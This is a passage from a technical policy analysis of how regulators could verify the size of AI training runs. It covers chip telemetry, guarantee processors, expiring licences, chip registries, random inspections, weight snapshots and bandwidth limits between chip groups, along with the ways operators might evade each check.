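Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

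In a run with Meta's layout, each log would soon list all 16,384 chips, because data passes along every pipeline and between all the replicas. In sixteen unrelated runs, each log would list only 1,024 chips. If sixteen groups trained one model but combined their weights only every 50 minutes, the lists in their logs would merge at the first exchange.

The logs stay small. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 megabytes for a million chips, or 3 megabytes for 100,000. A full record of every operation would be much harder to share because it would grow by 1 gigabyte per second on 100,000 chips, so for most other guarantees the processors would have to divide up the analysis.

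Guarantee processors can also condense the records they report, which Petrie and colleagues call "receipts". For example, they could combine receipts from three devices into a single statement that a result took fewer than a certain number of operations. The verifier would then learn whether the run complied, but not the exact figure or any other technical detail.

The count covers all computation that could have influenced a result, whether or not it was training, so a large service whose chips exchange data for months could also exceed a limit. If a model's weights carry the log of their training, a service that loads them would start with a high count. A rule would then have to treat changes to the weights differently from answers to users, which brings back the problem of separating training from inference.

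Data from outside the cluster is another weak point because it could contain the results of earlier computation missing from the log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor approve such data or that the system delay its use. They estimate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting repeatedly.

FlexHEG remains a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power at high resolution, but in April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip counting of operations as needing research and development. Where engineers place the guarantee processor affects how soon it could be deployed. A processor inside the chip would have the best access to data and be the hardest to tamper with, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace existing ones in frontier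 development. A modified network card could be deployed sooner, because operators can replace the card without replacing the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version suitable for existing chips could be designed and tested in under two years.

### Sending the verdict back

A cloud provider can act on a verdict without involving the chips, by closing an account, stopping a job or reducing a customer's capacity. Heim and colleagues rate action against accounts as highly feasible. Enforcement is harder when the operator owns the chips and the chips themselves must refuse a prohibited run. In the centralised design, the verdict then has to travel back to every chip in the run.

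A stop signal would be unreliable because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off switch is a licence that expires. The chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and the authority ends a prohibited run by refusing to renew it. Ansari describes one hardware design for such licensing, in which 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip each check the licence and can shut off essential circuits. Together, the blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors.

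The licence's length determines how much computation a run can complete after the authority decides to stop it. The table gives this as a share of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, at the average speeds that Meta and Fan and colleagues reported:

| Time left on the licence | 16,384 H100s | 100,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.2% | 4% |
| One day | 6% | 91% |
| One week | 40% | 640% |

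Daily classification would be fast enough to keep a cluster like Meta's in 2024 below the threshold, but much too slow for 100,000 newer chips. Investigation adds to the delay, and the larger cluster could perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in three days. The authority could avoid this delay by requiring approval before a run of that size starts.

Short licences make the chips depend on the authority's servers. If chips renew a one-day licence every 12 hours, the servers can be down for up to 12 hours before any chip stops. With a one-hour licence renewed every half hour, chips would begin to stop after 30 minutes, including those doing permitted work. If chips kept running without a licence during an outage, an owner could get around the rule by disconnecting them.

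Occasional failures also matter more in a large run, because the loss of one chip can stop the whole job. Suppose each renewal has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given chip. A run on 16,384 chips over 54 days would have, on average, about 21 failures with hourly renewals and about one with daily renewals. Retrying before the old licence expires would prevent most of these from interrupting training. Operators also replace broken chips regularly, so the authority would need a quick way to license the replacements.

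Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a chip run a basic set of safe workloads even after its licence expires. If that set included inference but not training, the chip would again need its own classifier, which would sometimes be wrong. A simpler fallback is to limit how many chips can work together. In one scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip checks the identity of its partners and exchanges data with no more than a set number of them. Only an authorised body can raise the limit, and if it lowers the limit, the chips reduce or shut down their communication. This restricts the size of a group without classifying its work, so it would also restrict large groups of chips used for inference.

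Enforcing a simple limit on operations with the travelling count requires no central verdict. Each guarantee processor would already have the run's total in its log and could block an operation that would exceed the limit. An outage at the authority would then affect only new approvals and rule updates. But a mistake in the rule or the count could stop a legitimate run before anyone had reviewed it. Heim and colleagues prefer to keep verification and enforcement separate, so that a suspected violation can lead to something less drastic than losing computing power.

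### What exists in late 2026

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, now generally available, already pools telemetry much as a run-level classifier would need. A program on each server collects readings from the CPUs, GPUs, NVLink and network, then sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Operators can view power, temperature, utilisation and errors for a single server or their whole fleet across several data centres. The service is free and optional, and NVIDIA has described it as a way to keep GPUs running and find configuration problems, not to classify workloads for a regulator.

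Fleet Intelligence also offers attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from the hardware, on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It checks daily or on request that each GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but it does not establish what the GPU is computing. The older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can send telemetry but do not support attestation.

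The service's monitoring program only reads data. NVIDIA says the platform has no kill switch and cannot change a GPU's settings, according to Converge Digest. A regulator who wanted to stop a run based on these readings would have to act through the operator or the cloud provider.

The main chip-security bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in May 2025 to prevent companies from smuggling advanced chips to China, not to classify workloads. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track a chip's location under the bill: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip itself. An industry group that includes NVIDIA called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately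 told him the company could meet them.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill and expected to release a final text in December. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The mechanism would have to help establish whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, but not what workload the chip was running.

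Location data could still help a verifier compile the list of chips needed for a run-level verdict. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines location verification as a way for regulators to find out where chips are. The method used affects how much the data would help with that list. An inventory at a data centre can show which chips share a building, but Petrie and colleagues note that estimates from signal delay are typically precise only to the country level, unless the reference point is very close to the chip.

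## Can readings from many chips be pooled without trusting the operator?

Pooled readings can mislead a verifier even when every number is correct. Suppose an operator trains a model the size of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips but submits readings from only 4,096 of them. The readings show a total of about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold, although the real total is 3.8 × 10²⁵.

A conclusion drawn from pooled readings depends on four assumptions: the readings are genuine, the pool includes every chip, the clocks agree, and the map of connections between chips is accurate. An operator who runs the chips, owns the building and lays the cables can affect whether each one holds.

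### Readings, clocks and cables

On current chips, the operator can alter the readings. Monfared and colleagues point out that the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that anyone with full control of the host server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Signing the readings would expose later changes, but a chip with a faulty or sabotaged counter would sign false readings too. O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers have mostly designed chip security to protect users, but here the user may be the attacker. They call for rigorous tests of existing secure components against this threat.

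Physical inspection offers some protection. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its digital safeguards, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector could find, especially if the chip is in tamper-evident packaging.

The chips' clocks must agree to within a small fraction of a training step. If a step takes 6 seconds, a 3-second error can make two chips in the same run appear unsynchronized, and a clock that runs ten parts per million fast gains nearly a second a day. The verifier could shift one record in time until it matches the other, but this would discard evidence. In the earlier example, where a cycle had 60 possible starting moments, a match between two chips gave a likelihood ratio of 60. If the verifier can choose the shift, any two regular cycles of the same length will match,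 and the ratio falls to 1. Only irregular events, such as a delayed step, would still provide evidence that the chips belong to the same run.

One solution is for the verifier to record when each reading arrives. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a design for monitoring data-centre traffic in which both sides timestamp each record on receipt. To reveal a training cadence, readings would have to arrive within a fraction of a second of being taken, not in daily batches. Batches would require a secure clock beside each chip, which O'Gara and colleagues say satellite-based location checks might also need.

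Inspectors can check the map of connections by tracing cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also suggests checking a data centre's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. But cables only show which chips could have exchanged data. Encrypted links, as in the FlexHEG proposal, would give better evidence, because the record of which chips received keys is also a map of the connections. The H100 can already encrypt its PCIe traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that the NVLink ports would need similar hardware. The map would also need frequent updates, because operators of large clusters regularly replace broken chips.

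### Is every chip in the pool?

O'Gara and colleagues call it "selective reporting" when an operator leaves out chips. In the opening example, this makes a run look a quarter of its real size. Signatures and accurate clocks don't prevent it.

Chips that the operator leaves out of the pool can still show up in the records of the chips it reports. In Meta's layout, each slice of the model has a group of 128 chips that share gradients. If each group passes its gradients around a ring and the operator reports only 32 of the 128 chips, at least two links in every ring lead to chips outside the pool. Across all the groups, the 12,288 unreported chips also draw up to 8.6 megawatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes the verifier has a facility meter outside the operator's control. That meter would show the extra power, and a power swing about four times as large as the reported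 chips would produce.

Neither trace is certain to appear. The operator might also edit the traffic records, and the meter does not help if the missing chips are in another building. Baker and colleagues therefore treat unknown chips and undeclared work on known chips as separate problems. A verifier who solves only one can still miss a large run.

The verifier needs a registry to find unknown chips. Shavit proposes one that lists the owner of every data-centre AI chip, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the required level of miniaturisation, so counting new chips at the factory may be relatively easy. Each holder would then be responsible for the chips until the next holder received them, and owners would report sales and losses.

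Random checks can keep such a registry honest. Suppose an operator moves 5,000 of its 100,000 registered H100s to a secret site. If inspectors ask to see 90 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%.

The checks have to be frequent, since 5,000 H100s working at Meta's average speed could perform 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. The operator also must not have time to bring a chip back after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen.

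A random sample from the registry can't reveal chips that were never in it. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and they expect tracing existing chips to be challenging. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, which can be done immediately. They consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

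People are another source of evidence about hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, partly because large projects involve so many people. Meta's Llama 3 paper, for example, lists 529 contributors. A small, loyal team could still keep a secret, and the number of people needed may fall as AI does more of the engineering.

A registered chip's records can also be missing for part of the time. Baker and colleagues describe chips that keep a count of their signed records that can only increase, so deleting a record leaves a gap. Chips also go offline for repairs, so the verifier has to decide how to treat gaps. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, the verifier could leave only about 3% of the chips' time unexplained, and ordinary downtime alone could reach that limit.

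### Instruments that the verifier owns

The verifier can avoid trusting the operator's chips by installing its own instruments. Baker and colleagues mainly consider analogue sensors, such as power meters, and network taps, which copy or log data passing through a connection. Both could be fitted to existing data centres. The current probe that Kimpson used to check declared work is a small-scale example of an analogue sensor.

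The operator then has to trust the verifier's equipment, which could hide hardware for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a simple, public design. The operator could take apart a random sample of the equipment and physically limit what the equipment transmits, while the verifier would seal it and check the seals. Inspectors could read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

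A power meter on each server can show how many hours its chips were active. Baker and colleagues would compare those hours with the work the operator declares, instead of relying on a label such as "training". They regard workload classification as useful but too coarse to meet any of their verification goals in full. Their version of compute accounting can be written as

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

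The weak point is the verifier's assumption about utilisation. Suppose an honest operator runs 16,384 H100s for 90 days at 400 trillion operations per second each, about 40% of their peak, and declares all 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If the verifier assumes that a competent operator would have achieved 50%, it will expect 6.3 × 10²⁵, and the difference of 1.2 × 10²⁵ will look like a hidden run above the EU's threshold. If the verifier instead assumes too low a figure, it could miss a real hidden run.

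Putting one sensor on each chip gives the smallest errors but would require millions of sensors worldwide, while one per rack is cheaper but less precise. Inspectors would also have to look for power cables and generators that bypass the meters.

Network taps provide better evidence of which chips work together, but the most informative places to tap are the hardest to reach. Links between chips in a server carry terabytes per second over proprietary connections, and Baker and colleagues think that tapping them would require redesigned hardware. Connections between servers follow more open standards and carry less data, around 100 gigabytes per second, but a tap that stored all of it would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

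Baker and colleagues want the contents of transfers to check them against the operator's declared code. Judging the size of a run requires much less information. A tap that logged only the transfer details LLMPrism uses would need little storage, and would still work if the operator encrypted the contents but left the addresses readable.

Cankaya and colleagues place their taps at the edge of the data centre, where all traffic to and from the outside world passes. The verifier receives only hashes, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal the data. Later, the verifier can pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The operator can use an optical splitter to check that only hashes leave.

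This design is intended to detect the results of a secret run as they leave the building. It does not show which chips inside exchange gradients, and the researchers leave taps on that internal traffic to later work. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Baker and colleagues list more unfinished work, including suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and software that can check tapped data against a declared workload.

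### What the pool reveals about a developer

Pooled telemetry shows much more of a developer's work than a single chip's record does. Readings from the whole cluster would reveal the model's size, the number of replicas and the number of pipeline stages. The verifier could then reverse the earlier step-time calculation to estimate the batch size, roughly 17 million tokens in Meta's case.

Meta published these figures, but many developers treat theirs as trade secrets. O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could help rivals catch up, and that even the fear of leaks could push developers to move faster. The number of chips is probably less sensitive than the layout. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish declaring which chips one owns from declaring how one uses them, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

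Blurring the data would protect the developer but remove the evidence. Rounding every timestamp to the nearest minute, for example, would erase a 6-second cadence. A better option is to keep the detailed readings in a place that both sides secure and release only the verdict. Baker and colleagues call such a place a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, and the operator controls what information leaves. A statement that a run is above or below 10²⁵ operations reveals almost nothing else about it. Baker and colleagues list building these clusters among the tasks still to be done.

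### When several providers each hold a part

A provider's report can cover every chip it owns and still be misleading. If four providers each host 4,096 of the 16,384 chips, each provider's records will be complete and accurate but will appear to show a run below the EU's threshold. O'Gara and colleagues identify this splitting as a problem for verifiers, and expect that distributed training could greatly increase the number of organisations whose hardware matters.

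Combining the providers' records requires common customer identifiers and a common clock. It also requires traffic records from the edge of each data centre, because the four parts communicate over outside networks. If the parts exchange their weights every 50 minutes, one provider's records show a large transfer leaving and another's show it arriving. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its time or approximate size. With a device like Cankaya and colleagues' at each site, a verifier could challenge these transfers and find out whether they contained model weights.

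Competing providers may not want to show each other their customers' records, so an independent body would probably have to combine them. For international agreements, Shavit suggests treating all the world's chips as if they had one owner and sampling from the whole stock. This would not require matching telemetry across providers, but it depends on a different kind of evidence from each chip.

### A snapshot from a single chip

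In Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware occasionally copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip stores a hash of it or sends the hash to a server the verifier trusts. The operator also keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes the settings, the training data in order and regular checkpoints of the full model.

An inspector can then check a chip as follows:

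1. The inspector reads the hash from the chip.
2. The operator provides the matching weights and the transcript of the run that supposedly produced them, inside a trusted cluster.
3. The cluster repeats randomly chosen sections of the training and checks that they lead from one checkpoint to the next.
4. It also checks that the chip's snapshot matches the weights that the transcript predicts for that moment.

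A single chip can provide strong evidence because the weights it holds depend on the whole run. At every step, each weight changes according to gradients from all the replicas. If the operator claimed that a chip in a 16,384-chip run had belonged to one of sixteen smaller runs, repeating the declared run should produce different weights. Billions of weights would be extremely unlikely to match by chance.

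Shavit stresses that a snapshot is useless without the transcript, because the verifier would not know how many other slices the model had. With the transcript, a snapshot from one chip can establish the size of a run, which the chip's telemetry cannot do. This suggests that single-chip telemetry is weak because of what it measures, rather than because it comes from only one chip. Many different runs produce similar power and traffic readings, while the weights are specific to one run.

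The verifier therefore needs to find only one chip from the run. If each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, about 95% of chips will have at least one after 30 days. Suppose a run on 16,384 chips has continued for 30 days after passing the legal limit, and the operator owns 100,000 chips. A randomly chosen chip then has a 15.6% chance of holding an incriminating snapshot, and checking 14 chips gives at least a 90% chance of finding one.

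Training runs are harder to find when they are smaller and the stock of chips is larger. Shavit considered a run of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of finding it within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 checks per year. If each inspector made 1,000 checks per year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

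Shavit also proves that an operator cannot lower the chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time each. The total chip time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, but they end up on more chips. Take a run that needs 30,000 chip-days, in a stock of 100,000 chips from which the verifier checks 100:

| How the operator divides the run | Chips with at least one snapshot | Chance of detection |
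|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 30 days | About 950 | 62% |
| 10,000 chips for 3 days | About 2,590 | 93% |

In Shavit's calculations, using fewer chips for longer reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, because the verifier has more opportunities to check each chip. Spreading a run across groups or sites can make each part look harmless in telemetry, but if the verifier uses snapshots, it puts incriminating evidence in more places.

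The theorem assumes the verifier can sample from all the chips, so the proposal still needs a complete registry. The theorem also assumes the verifier can recognise a false transcript, which Shavit leaves as an open problem. For example, an operator might declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce, but this would not rule out every deception. Baker and colleagues describe further checks and say it is unclear which combination would be enough.

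This approach also requires workload classification, though to a lesser extent. The firmware has to find the weights in the chip's memory, but the same chips also run programs that have no weights, such as climate models. Shavit found no simple way to tell these programs from the ones with weights and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt at first. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the operator had agreed to have monitored.

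### Limiting what groups can exchange

Another approach, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, is to make a large run impractical by restricting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text of an inference service but not the gradients of a training run. The verifier doesn't need to access the code or classify what each group is doing.

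Suppose the outside connection carries 1 megabit per second, compared with 400 gigabits for a typical network port in an AI cluster. For a model with 405 billion weights, the difference looks like this:

| Data crossing the group's boundary | Amount | Time or rate |
|---|---|---|
| One full set of gradients, at 4 bytes per weight | 1.6 terabytes | 150 days at the limit |
| The same gradients over 128 ordinary ports | 1.6 terabytes | A quarter of a second |
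| Answers from a busy service, at 4 bytes per token | 15,600 tokens per second | 0.5 megabits per second |

The last row assumes that 128 H100s generate text at 10% of their peak speed. The answers fit within the limit only if they leave the group as bare tokens. Cankaya and colleagues note that chatbot services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which would raise the rate to about 25 megabits per second. Computers outside the group would have to add the formatting.

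A group cut off in this way could not quickly reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by itself. At Meta's average speed, 128 H100s would need about six years. At the speed Fan and colleagues measured, 128 GB300s would need just over two years, so the permitted group size would have to shrink as chips improve.

Scher and Thiergart think operators could implement the limit with minor changes to existing technology, but the limit depends on physical access and continued monitoring. The map of connections must also be accurate, because one unreported cable could join two groups. O'Gara and colleagues add that a few compromised devices might be enough to link groups meant to be separate.

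Advances in distributed training are a longer-term weakness. If groups exchange weights every 50 minutes instead of every step, each group needs about 4.3 gigabits per second. That is still more than 4,000 times the limit in this example, but better compression and less frequent exchanges would narrow the gap. Smaller models also require less data to be exchanged, and more efficient algorithms may make them as capable as today's larger ones.

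The limit would also interfere with ordinary services. Loading a new 810-gigabyte model through the slow connection would take 75 days, so operators would need a supervised way to install updates. Huawei's 144-chip groups for DeepSeek-V3 would not fit within the 128-chip boundary, even though they only generate text.
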